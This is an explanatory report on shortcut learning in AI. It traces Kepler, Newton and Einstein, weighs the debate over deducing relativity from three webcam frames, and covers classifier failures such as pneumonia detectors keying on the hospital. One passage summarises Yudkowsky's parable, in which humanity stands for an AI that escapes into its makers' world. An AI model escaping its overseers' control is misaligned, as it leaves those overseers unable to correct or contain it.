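# Shortcut learning and the fast acquisition of physical laws by AI systems

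## How the laws of motion were found, and two meanings of "shortcut"

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning system learns a rule that scores well on its training task and on similar tests, but breaks down when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such failures under this name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They open with a comparison to physics, where Isaac Newton's 1687 law of gravitation gave one simple explanation for tides, planetary orbits and falling objects, which people had largely thought were unrelated.

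Whether a learning machine could reach such a law much sooner than people did is an open question. In everyday English, a quick way to the law would be called a "shortcut". The technical sense is nearly the opposite, because a learner that takes such a shortcut never reaches the law, although it scores on tests as if it had. This report uses "shortcut" only for a rule that scores well without being the law, and calls a quicker way to a true law "a faster route". A physical law is a compact rule that holds across situations, including ones that nobody used to find it.

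### Brahe's data and Kepler's ellipse

The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe (1546–1601) recorded planetary observations for 30 years without a telescope. According to MacTutor's *Kepler's Planetary Laws*, his instruments sometimes reached an accuracy of 2 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). Johannes Kepler joined him in Prague around 1600, and Brahe gave him Mars to work on. That was lucky, since Mars is the only planet whose orbit differs from a circle enough for an astronomer to detect with the naked eye. Even so, the short axis of its orbit is only 0.4 percent shorter than the long one.

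Kepler began with the best model that traditional astronomy allowed, in which Mars moved on a circle at a speed that looked uniform from one off-centre point. He had twelve oppositions, moments when the Sun, the Earth and Mars stand in line. He fitted the model to four of them, and it matched the longitudes of the other eight to within 2 arcminutes, which was as closely as Brahe's data could test it. When he brought in the latitudes, the planet's height above or below the plane of the Earth's orbit, an error of 8 arcminutes appeared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johannes Kepler*, he trusted Brahe's observations too much to dismiss the error, and he credited those eight minutes with the reform of all astronomy. If Brahe's readings had been accurate only to 10 arcminutes, Kepler would presumably have kept the circle.

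Kepler used old mathematics, namely Euclid's geometry and a few results from Archimedes. He did the arithmetic by hand, without logarithms, which John Napier did not publish until 1614. The harder part was giving up the axioms that planets move in circles and at uniform speed. His first two laws, published in 1609, are that a planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. His third, published in 1619, is that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008) puts the gain in accuracy over earlier planetary models at nearly a hundredfold.

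Kepler also looked for the causes of planetary motion, and historians disagree about how close he came to finding them. McMullin (1998), in *Kepler, Johannes (1571–1630)*, credits him with proposing forces between the Sun and planets that depend on distance, and so with pointing the way to Newton. According to MacTutor, he could not have conceived of an attracting Sun, because in the Aristotelian physics he grew up with, a force acts by contact and moves a body only in the direction of the push. He supposed instead that the Sun rotates and its rays sweep the planets around.

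### Newton's force law

Kepler's laws were not yet established when Newton worked on planetary motion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, by 1680 Newton knew of seven ways to calculate planetary orbits, all about equally accurate, and only two of them used the equal-areas rule.

The first hint of the force law came from combining two results. In 1673, Christiaan Huygens had published the mathematics of uniform circular motion, in which the force that holds a body on a circle of radius *r* with period *T* is proportional to *r*/*T*². Kepler's third law makes *T*² proportional to *r*³, so the force is proportional to *r*/*r*³, or 1/*r*², the inverse square of the distance.

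This works only for circles. Robert Hooke in 1679 and Edmond Halley in 1684 asked Newton the harder question of what path a body follows under an inverse-square force if its distance from the centre can vary. In November 1684 Newton sent Halley nine pages answering that the path is an ellipse, or a parabola or hyperbola if the body moves fast enough. He also proved that any force directed at a fixed centre produces equal areas in equal times. Kepler's second law therefore holds for all such forces and cannot by itself show that the force is inverse-square.

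Newton's nine pages grew to five hundred because he asked how the planets affect one another. If every body attracts every other with a force proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance, then the planets pull on each other and on the Sun, and no planet moves exactly on an ellipse or travels the same orbit twice. This work required new concepts, including mass, and ended the old division between the science of the heavens and the science of the Earth. In *Philosophiae naturalis principia mathematica*, Newton asks the reader to imagine a projectile thrown harder and harder until it goes around the Earth without landing. Gravity may hold the Moon in orbit in the same way.

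### Predicting a path and knowing a law

Anyone who has fitted Kepler's ellipse to Mars can predict where Mars will be next year, but little else. Newton's law also applies to the stone, the Moon and comets. Newton had only a few rough sightings of each comet, but his method matched the observed positions of a comet of 1723 to within 1 arcminute. Halley, who published his research on comets in 1705, recognised that the comet of 1682, now named after him, had followed much the same track as the comet of 1607, which suggested that it returns every 75 years.

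The law did not explain all this at once. Newton correctly identified the pull of the Sun and Moon as the cause of the tides, but he left out the Earth's rotation and the part of the pull that matters most, and Pierre-Simon Laplace had to supply a working theory in the 1770s. Newton could also account for only about half of the slow turning of the Moon's orbit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the *Principia* lists unfinished work on eleven major questions, which later astronomers spent much of the eighteenth century completing. The law gave them a reason to take every remaining discrepancy seriously, because if the law was exact, each one had to have a physical cause that they could look for.

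In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use the step from Kepler to Newton as the standard for judging a transformer trained on planetary orbits. A transformer is the neural network design behind current language models, and it predicts the next item of a sequence from earlier ones. They ask whether such a network only predicts sequences well or also has a world model, meaning an internal description of the state and rules of the system that produced the data, usable for tasks other than the one it trained on. For a planet and its sun, the state consists of the masses, the relative positions and the relative velocities. From these one can compute the next position and also the force, which a list of positions does not include.

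They simplify the history when they call Kepler's predictions nearly perfect, but the calculated positions of planets were sometimes off by a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. The distinction still holds, because it depends on which questions a rule can answer rather than how accurately it answers one of them.

### Einstein and the last 43 arcseconds

Newton's law has its own limits. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns. According to Big Think, the other planets cause 532 arcseconds of this turning per century (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute). Another 43 arcseconds per century had no Newtonian explanation.

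Albert Einstein explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit without new observations of the planet, but he needed mathematics he did not know, so he turned to the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. Sauer (2013), in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity*, describes their joint theory of 1913 as a precursor of the final one. Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested the 1913 theory on Mercury. *Excerpts from How Einstein Found His Field Equations* (2021) reports that it accounted for 18 of the 43 arcseconds. The final theory of November 1915 accounted for all 43.

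General relativity changed the concept again. In this theory, no force pulls on the apple or the Moon; both respond to the curvature of space and time. Newton's law remains as a limiting case, very accurate where gravity is weak and bodies move slowly. John D. Norton, a historian of science at the University of Pittsburgh, stresses that general relativity was not discovered by fitting a formula to data.

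Einstein caused part of the delay himself. A notebook analysed by Norton, in *history of general relativity*, shows that he considered the correct equations, rejected them in 1913, and returned to them two years later. Einstein came to think that he had lost three years by neglecting mathematical simplicity as a guide, according to Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*.

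### Many rules fit the same data

Why should simplicity have been a guide at all? The reason is underdetermination: any finite set of data fits many rules. Suppose someone drops a stone and takes as the unit of length the distance it falls in the first second (about 4.9 metres). The readings are:

| Time (seconds) | Distance fallen (units) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 |

The rules *d* = *t*² and *d* = *t*³ − 2*t*² + 2*t* both fit all three readings. At 3 seconds the first gives 9 units and the second 15; at 10 seconds they give 100 and 820. A fourth reading of 9 units at 3 seconds would eliminate the second rule, but *t*² + *t*(*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) passes through all four points, and the same construction works for any number of readings.

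Taken alone, the turning of the Moon's orbit implies a force inversely proportional to the distance raised to the power 2 and 4/243. Newton kept the exponent at 2 and attributed the small fraction to the Sun's pull, but his figure for that pull was twice too large. When the French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut later found that the theory accounted for only half of the turning, his first idea was to add a 1/*r*⁴ term to the law. He eventually resolved the discrepancy without it. Either amended law would have fitted the Moon's motion, at least for a while.

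Newton had complained of this problem years earlier, in a controversy over his papers on light, writing that "numerous hypotheses may be devised" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*). His remedy was to work out mathematically what motions a range of possible forces would produce, then use observations to choose among the forces. For example, an inverse-square force keeps the long axis of an undisturbed orbit still, while most other forces make it turn. But the observations were approximate, so they could support only an approximate law. To treat the law as exact and universal, Newton relied on explicit "Rules of Reasoning" for how far to generalise from what has held so far.

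A learning machine has no such page of rules, but its inductive bias serves the same purpose. This bias is the kind of rule it tends to choose when several fit the data equally well. Given the three readings of the stone, a learner that prefers polynomials of low degree arrives at *t*² and predicts 9 units at 3 seconds. One that repeats the nearest known reading predicts 4. The readings alone don't determine which is right. Vafa and colleagues base this point on the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over every function that could have produced the data. A learner can do well only on the functions it favours, so to learn physics quickly it has to favour the functions that physics uses. One option is to favour simple functions. Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal of learning, takes that preference to its limit by weighing every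 computable explanation by the length of its shortest program.

### Tests that can expose a shortcut

The two rules for the stone never differ by more than 0.39 units between 0 and 2 seconds. If readings are uncertain by half a unit, more measurements in that range will hardly help tell the rules apart. Such measurements are in-distribution tests, meaning that their cases are drawn in the same way as the training data. At 10 seconds, the rules differ by 720 units. A reading there is an out-of-distribution test because it differs systematically from the training data.

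Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training image, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position, and all three rules also score well on new images made the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance. It had learned to use position, which makes its rule a shortcut. The designers wanted it to use shape, the intended solution, but nothing in the training images marked shape as the right rule. A convolutional network trained on the same images could not have taken this shortcut, because it has a different inductive bias: its design treats all parts of an image alike.

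Kepler's circle fits the definition of a shortcut well. It matched eight oppositions that he had not used to fit it, but failed on latitudes. He checked the latitudes because he believed that astronomy should describe the real path of a body through space, whereas many astronomers would have accepted a device that gave the right angles. On a strict reading, even Newton's law might count as a shortcut, since it fails for Mercury. But Newton's law applied much more widely. It held for tides and comets and was off by 43 arcseconds per century for Mercury, while the circle failed for the same planet and years it had been fitted to.

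A machine would have saved some of the time in this story, but other delays look harder to remove. Kepler wrote that he went through at least seventy rounds of one calculation, which a computer would finish almost immediately. But Mars comes into opposition only about once every 26 months, and Kepler had passive data, observations that a learner receives without choosing or controlling what happens in them. Faster thinking would not have made oppositions more frequent, although better instruments might have reduced the number he needed. It is hardest to tell whether a machine could have made the changes of concept sooner. They may have taken so long because people cling to circles and to forces that push, or because any learner without the right inductive bias would have been stuck in the same places.

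## The falling apple and how much physics a few video frames contain

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that people make very poor use of what they see. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps ranked below Newton's mechanics. It might need only one frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. This would be an extreme case of discovering physical laws quickly.

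### The message in the stars

In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star per second as seen from Earth. People read each change as one bit. The bits fall into groups of 32, and after 512 groups the pattern roughly repeats, as the rows of a picture would. The flickering stops after 256 such rows, which take about a month and a half.

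Physicists then have ten years to study this single frame, and they are left with two theories. In one, the picture is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to a fixed local rule. To check for overfitting, teachers show gifted students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the remaining 224. The students keep arriving at the same two theories. When a second frame comes, its first 128 bits already fit small motions in the five-dimensional space but look nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. The automaton theory was a shortcut that passed every in-distribution test within the first picture but failed on the second.

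The physicists get their first information about accelerations from the third frame and have to revise their equations heavily. The fourth frame adds little. Yudkowsky meant the story as a parable in which humanity stands for an AI and the slow-witted aliens for its makers, and it ends with the humans escaping into the aliens' world. But he also uses it to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently.

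### Why so little data might be enough

Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limits what a learner can deduce. On average, one more bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Suppose that each hypothesis predicts the next bit outright, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 have a total probability of *p*. With probability *p*, the bit is a 1 and eliminates the other hypotheses, whose total probability is 1 − *p*. With probability 1 − *p*, it is a 0 and eliminates *p*. The expected probability eliminated is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. A particular bit can eliminate more than half if the learner considered it unlikely.

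At best, then, *n* bits of evidence single out one hypothesis in 2ⁿ. In *Einstein’s Arrogance*, Yudkowsky applies this limit to hunches as well as conscious reasoning. Nobody can find one target among a million with only 19 bits of evidence, because 2¹⁹ is about 524,000.

He thinks this limit leaves plenty of room, because the laws of physics can be written down briefly. In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), he puts the true laws at "500 bits, or whatever the size", about as much information as 63 typed characters. That number is a guess, but three uncompressed frames from a 640 × 480 colour webcam hold about 22 million bits, so one useful bit in every 44,000 would be enough to pick out a 500-bit law.

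It remains to show that people fall far short of the limit. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it, so a reasoner can have the mathematics ready before the data arrive. Yudkowsky writes in *Einstein's Speed* that Einstein had almost no experimental data when he invented general relativity. A University of Maryland lecture, *General relativity and its tests*, likewise attributes the theory to philosophy rather than observation.

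Historians and physicists disagree about what guided Einstein instead. Einstein later credited mathematical simplicity, but Smolin (2015), in *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity*, calls that a myth and argues that he followed physical insights, which came from requiring a coherent account of nature. Either way, he is a weak precedent for inferring physics from a few frames of a falling apple. *Einstein's Arrogance* argues that he must already have had enough evidence to single out his equations, or he could not have got them right. He had that evidence in compressed form, as Newton's mechanics, the laws of electromagnetism and his own special relativity, which all rested on many earlier experiments, whereas the webcam reasoner has only three frames.

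### Solomonoff induction and its error bound

Yudkowsky's standard of efficiency is Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable ideal that favours short programs. It works as follows. Feed a universal computer a program made of coin flips. The chance of producing one particular program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long is 2^(−ℓ(*p*)). The prior probability of a string of data *x* is then the sum over all programs whose output begins with *x*:

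*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*))

As each new bit arrives, the learner discards the programs that predicted it wrongly. It then predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the remaining programs.

If a program of *K* bits generates the data, the learner makes at most *K* mistakes, however long the data run. The learner never discards that program, so the total weight of the remaining programs never falls below 2^(−*K*). Each time the learner predicts the wrong bit, it discards programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1, so it can halve at most *K* times.

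Ray Solomonoff, who devised the method, proved a similar bound for data that are partly random. The expected squared gap between the learner's probability for the next bit and the true probability, summed over all bits, is at most (ln 2 / 2)*K*, where *K* is now the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. If that program is 500 bits long, the sum is at most about 173, which is very little if the data run to millions of bits.

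But *K* is the length of a program for everything in the data. For a webcam video, that program has to specify the laws of physics and also the camera, the light, the apple and where in the universe all this is happening. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* points out that a description of the Earth alone is much longer than the laws that produce the whole universe, because it has to specify where the Earth is. So the 500 bits cover only part of what the learner has to find.

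Another limitation is that the bound applies only to wrong predictions. A learner can predict every frame of a falling apple from the rule that falling things near the ground accelerate at a constant rate, without learning that masses attract each other. That rule fails for the Moon, so if the law of gravitation is the intended solution, constant acceleration is a shortcut. A learner that prefers short programs would favour this shortcut on the apple data.

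### What three frames measure

At 30 frames a second, the interval Δ*t* between frames is a thirtieth of a second. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be the distances the apple has fallen in the three frames. Two successive differences give two average speeds, and the change from one to the other gives the acceleration:

*x*₃ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₁ = *g*Δ*t*² = 9.81 × (1/30)² ≈ 0.011 metres

This second difference, about 1.1 centimetres, is the only measurement of acceleration in the clip. If each position has an independent error of 1 millimetre, the errors combine to √(1 + 4 + 1), or about 2.4 millimetres, which gives *g* with an error of about 22 percent. If the learner initially considered every value between −10 and +10 centimetres equally likely, the measurement provides about four bits of information, out of the 22 million bits in the file.

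Even that assumes the learner knows the frame rate and the scale. Without them, it can measure the acceleration only in pixels per frame squared, and nobody would recognise 9.81 in that number. Three frames also cannot test whether the acceleration is constant, because some parabola passes through any three points. That test needs at least four frames, and with the same errors, four frames would not reveal a change in acceleration smaller than about 40 percent.

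Near the surface of a planet of mass *M* and radius *R*, the predictions of relativity differ from Newton's by a fraction of order *GM*/(*Rc*²), where *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* the speed of light. For the Earth this fraction is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which changes the 1.1 centimetres by about 8 picometres. That is less than a tenth of the width of a hydrogen atom, and far smaller than the measurement error of 2.4 millimetres.

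If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected evidence from this difference is half the square of its ratio to the error, which here comes to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. A camera filming falling apples continuously, with ten new sets of three frames every second, would need more than 400 million years to collect one bit. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the learner is given the exact value of *g*. A learner that has to estimate *g* from the same frames would absorb the correction into its estimate.

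A longer clip improves the estimate of *g* but hardly helps to detect relativity. One second of video, about 30 frames over a fall of nearly 5 metres, would determine *g* to about 0.05 percent, which is still some 700,000 times too coarse to reveal relativistic effects. By the end of that second, the apple is moving at almost 10 metres per second and air drag is roughly a tenth of its weight, so the learner would have to account for drag long before it could detect those effects.

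### Newton or Einstein: the prior decides

Under Solomonoff induction, the odds between the two theories after the frames are

P(Newton | frames) / P(Einstein | frames) = [P(frames | Newton) / P(frames | Einstein)] × 2^(*K*ᴱ − *K*ᴺ)

where *K*ᴱ and *K*ᴺ are the lengths of the shortest programs for the two theories, each with whatever it needs to produce the video. The factor in square brackets is the only place where the apple comes in, and it will typically be within a few billionths of 1. The odds after watching are the odds before watching:

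| Assumed extra length of Einstein's program | Odds, Newton to Einstein |
|---|---|
| −10 bits (Einstein's is shorter) | 1 to 1,024 |
| 0 bits | 1 to 1 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 |
| 20 bits | about 1 million to 1 |
| 50 bits | about 10¹⁵ to 1 |

Nobody knows which row is right, and the frames don't help to choose one. With data on Mercury's orbit, the choice would hardly matter. If astronomers measure the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century of its precession with an error of 4 arcseconds, the same formula gives about 83 bits of evidence in favour of Einstein, enough to outweigh the prior in any row of the table.

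### titotal's objections

In 2023 titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, wrote a long reply to Yudkowsky's one paragraph. He begins by granting that if the apple turns slightly between two frames, a clever learner could conclude that it is seeing a solid object in three dimensions. Marks near the apple's centre would shift more than marks near its edge, and some would vanish at one side while new ones appeared at the other. He also grants that a third frame would suggest that motion can speed up.

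He objects that this early progress is a poor predictor of later progress. Once the learner is confident that acceleration is constant, the 2,001st frame adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. More raw bits don't help either if they contain no new information. For example, a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records no more about a dark room than a toy camera does.

He then asks what two apples falling side by side would suggest about gravity. They fall in the same direction at the same rate and do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. He gives figures for two apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, but several of them are wrong. The force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and dividing by the mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, more than ten times his value. Other results change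 with it:

| Two isolated apples, starting at rest | titotal | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of each | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they meet, as point masses | 5 days | about 30 hours |

His conclusion still holds by a wide margin after the corrections. A webcam cannot resolve 1.3 nanometres, and by his estimate a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, some seven billion times the attraction. Averaging over many videos would not solve the problem, because two apples close together also disturb the air between them, which might draw them together in every video. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, he needed a torsion balance, very heavy lead balls and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal argues that such an experiment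 is designed to isolate one variable, which a webcam will not do by accident.

The learner also has to consider rival explanations, such as that the camera may be inside an accelerating spaceship, that the ground may pull on everything with a constant force, or that objects may naturally speed up unless something stops them. To prefer Newton's law, the learner would have to assume that there is an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times farther away. Even if it guessed that masses attract, it would have no reason to choose an inverse square over an inverse cube, because the Earth's pull weakens by only about 3 parts in ten million per metre of height, far too little for the frames to reveal.

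titotal is just as doubtful about the blade of grass. How far a blade bends depends on its weight and stiffness, and the stiffness comes from structures inside its cells that no webcam can resolve. The learner knows none of these quantities, so it can fit the same curve with many combinations of them.

As evidence that favoured relativity, he cites Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds as it grazes the Sun. He gives the Mercury anomaly as 38 arcseconds per century instead of 43, but a video of an apple does not show either value.

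titotal also tricked his readers. At the start of the essay he showed them pictures of an apple and of grass and invited them to look for relativity in both, but the pictures were computer graphics made by software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. He argues that if a learner may be looking at a simulation, the preference for simple explanations counts even more strongly against relativity, since nobody simulating one apple would bother to program relativity in.

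### What his critics answered

titotal's essay also appeared on the forum LessWrong, as *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, and many of the comments there defend some part of Yudkowsky's claim. One complaint was that titotal had attacked something too strong. He took Yudkowsky to mean that Newton's law would be near the top of the list after three frames, and that relativity would be fairly likely after one frame each of apple and grass. Yudkowsky had only put relativity under consideration. A superintelligence might keep vastly more hypotheses in play than the three or four that a person can manage, one commenter noted, and even its leading hypothesis might have a small probability.

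On that reading the claim is much easier to believe, but it has much less to do with the apple. Solomonoff induction includes every computable theory, relativity among them, before the first frame arrives, and the third frame doesn't change relativity's ranking against Newton's theory. titotal anticipated this, remarking that a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's law without having deduced it. A learner with a shorter list, say the best million theories, would be a more interesting case. Whether relativity made that list would depend on the prior and on how many simpler theories fitted the frames.

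Other commenters thought titotal had focused on the wrong part of the frames. The fall supplies one number, but the frames also contain shadows, reflections and water droplets that bend light. A learner could work out from the shadows where the light comes from. If it had the apple's spectrum (the amount of light at each wavelength), it might identify water and infer some chemistry. Studying light can also lead to relativity, since Einstein reached special relativity through the laws of electromagnetism.

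titotal answered that a webcam doesn't record a spectrum. It records three totals for each point, one each through a red, a green and a blue filter, and the learner doesn't know what the filters let through. He allowed that a proper spectrograph might lead a learner to guess that light comes in discrete packets, but he did not think it would lead to gravity. The commenters are right that the pictures hold far more information than the fall does. None of them showed that this extra information favours general relativity over the alternatives, and that is what the claim needs.

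The longest argument was about whether relativity is complicated at all. An approximately inverse-square force, one commenter pointed out, is what both theories predict, so a learner who had inferred such a force would have no evidence for Newton over Einstein. Treating Newton as the default is itself a judgement about simplicity. Einstein's field equations fit on one line:

*R*μν − ½*Rg*μν + Λ*g*μν = κ*T*μν

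The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy in them. The equation might look as natural as Newton's to a mind as familiar with curved geometry as people are with flat geometry. titotal objected that the equation becomes very long when its symbols are expanded. He added that he would simulate an apple with neither theory, just a constant downward force, which takes less code and gives the same picture.

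His opponent replied that he was confusing two kinds of simplicity, how quickly code runs and how briefly a law can be stated. Physicists regard the theory of the force that binds quarks as elegant, although they often cannot solve its equations numerically. Solomonoff's prior counts only length, so it does not penalise relativity for being slow to compute. This is a good answer to titotal's remark about lines of code for an apple, but it is weaker against the constant downward force, which is both short to state and quick to run.

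By the end the two had moved closer. titotal agreed that relativity might count as simpler for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, because special relativity had already joined space and time, but he did not accept this for a learner with three frames. His opponent said he was deliberately not defending the three-frame claim.

There may be no neutral way to settle this dispute, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Changing languages alters any length by no more than a fixed number of bits, roughly the size of a translator between the two. This constant stops mattering with endless data, but it matters a great deal with three frames, since a shift of 20 bits changes the odds a millionfold. The physicist David Deutsch goes further in Plus' *Is the Universe simple or complex?*, arguing that even the rules of logical inference, and so what counts as a proof,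 depend on the laws of physics. If so, people may be unable to judge objectively which of two theories is simpler. The physicist Ard Louis offers a more hopeful view in the University of Oxford's *Kolmogorov complexity*, suggesting that many natural processes may be strongly biased towards simple outputs. That would justify a general preference for short programs, but it would not determine how many bits separate Newton's theory from Einstein's.

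### Computing power, encoding and the choice of data

The claim assumes unlimited computing power as well as a prior that happens to favour the right laws. There are about 10¹⁵⁰ possible programs of 500 bits. A machine that had tested a billion billion programs every second since the Big Bang would only have finished those of up to about 118 bits. So no physical reasoner, however intelligent, could test them all. It would need ways to go straight to promising theories, and the error bound does not apply to a learner that does this.

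Readers of the original story saw the gap between the ideal learner and anything a person could build. One asked for a small demonstration that would run a limited version of the learner on three frames of a ball to see whether it produced relativity, but expected nothing like modern physics. The reply was that any AI able to pass the test would be too dangerous to test.

In a small 2022 experiment, LessWrong readers tried to find the short program that had produced a file of 2,095 numbers, and they succeeded in two days. A follow-up post, *Challenge*, offered a harder file made by a program of similar length and complexity, and its author did not expect anyone to solve it. Each number in the first file depended in a simple way on two earlier ones. The second program ran for nearly ten minutes, so there were far more steps to undo. A short law can therefore be very hard to recover from its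 output.

The claim also depends on the learner being able to read the encoding, which titotal grants. In Yudkowsky's story, people find the width of the picture because neighbouring groups of bits resemble one another. Science News describes a method by the computer scientist Hector Zenil for automatically recovering the number and size of a message's dimensions. The article's example is a picture, 23 pixels wide and 73 high, that radio astronomers at Arecibo sent into space. It looks random if the receiver arranges the bits at any other width. But a webcam normally compresses its video, which removes the repetition that reveals the width. The learner would have to discover the compression scheme first, and that scheme might easily be longer than 500 bits.

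Even granting all this, the data have to be relevant to the question. Some readers of the 2008 story noticed that its humans bring a lifetime of experience and the science of their own universe to the first grid. A learner that has read physics books also starts with prior knowledge, but that knowledge came from other people's experiments, not from the apple. To gather the evidence itself, the learner would have to film Mercury for years, or the stars near the Sun during an eclipse.

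## Image classifiers that learned the wrong cue

Neural networks, unlike the ideal learner in the falling-apple argument, can actually be built. The best-studied cases of a network scoring well for the wrong reason are image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Geirhos and colleagues place these cases within a nested set of decision rules. Most possible rules fail even on the training data. For instance, a rule that calls a picture a star whenever it contains a white pixel fails because pictures of moons contain white pixels too. Some rules fit the training pictures only through accidents of those pictures and fail on new ones made the same way, which is called overfitting. Shortcuts still work on new pictures made the same way (in distribution), but only the intended solution also works on pictures that differ from the training set in other ways (out of distribution).

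Animals can also learn the wrong cue. Rats in a laboratory (at the University of Oxford, according to The Gradient's *Shortcuts*) learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by telling apart slightly different colours, although rats have crude colour vision at best. They were actually smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared when the researchers controlled for smell. The story is an unpublished anecdote that the psychologist Nicholas Rawlins told one of Geirhos's co-authors in the early 1990s and confirmed by email in 2019. Geirhos and colleagues conclude from it that nobody should credit a machine with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score equally well.

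### Cows on grass, in numbers

In an example with invented numbers, a network has to tell cows from camels. In its training pictures, 95 percent of the cows stand on grass and 95 percent of the camels stand on sand. A rule based only on the ground is right 95 percent of the time, while one based on the animal's shape is right 90 percent of the time because some animals are blurred or half hidden.

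| Test pictures | Ground rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 95% | 90% |
| Each animal equally often on grass and sand | 50% | 90% |
| Mix reversed: 95% of cows on sand, 95% of camels on grass | 5% | 90% |

Anyone who saw only the first row would choose the ground rule. Combining the two rules would not do better. If the shape rule errs equally often on both kinds of ground, the rules disagree on 140 of every 1,000 training pictures. The ground rule is right on 95 of those and the shape rule on 45, so the best policy on the training data is to follow the ground every time, and a million more pictures from the same source would not change that.

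Real networks make this kind of mistake. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a "herd of grazing sheep". Texture can also mislead a network. When a picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, standard classifiers label it an elephant.

### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

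Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well a medical classifier works outside the hospital where it was trained. They used 158,323 chest X-rays, of which 112,120 came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at the NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana.

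They trained one convolutional network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on images from both sites, holding out a fifth of the patients at each of these sites for testing. For pneumonia, they used the Indiana images only as an outside test. Each score below is the chance that a network rates a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

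| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospital systems scored 0.931 on the pooled data, but within either system it did no better than the network trained on that system alone. Most of its apparent gain came from comparing patients across hospitals, where knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helps a great deal. About 92 percent of the pneumonia images in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of the others came from the NIH. A trivial model that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

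Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95 percent of the NIH test images and 99.98 percent of the Mount Sinai ones. Retellings often attribute this result to the pneumonia detector itself. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent confidence. This contradicts The Gradient's report that the classifier looked only at the metal tokens technicians place on patients to mark left and right. Image processing or compression may have left traces throughout the images.

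A network can identify the hospital, but the pneumonia detector may not have used this information. To find out, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each site, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | Score on new images from both | Score in Indiana |
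|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

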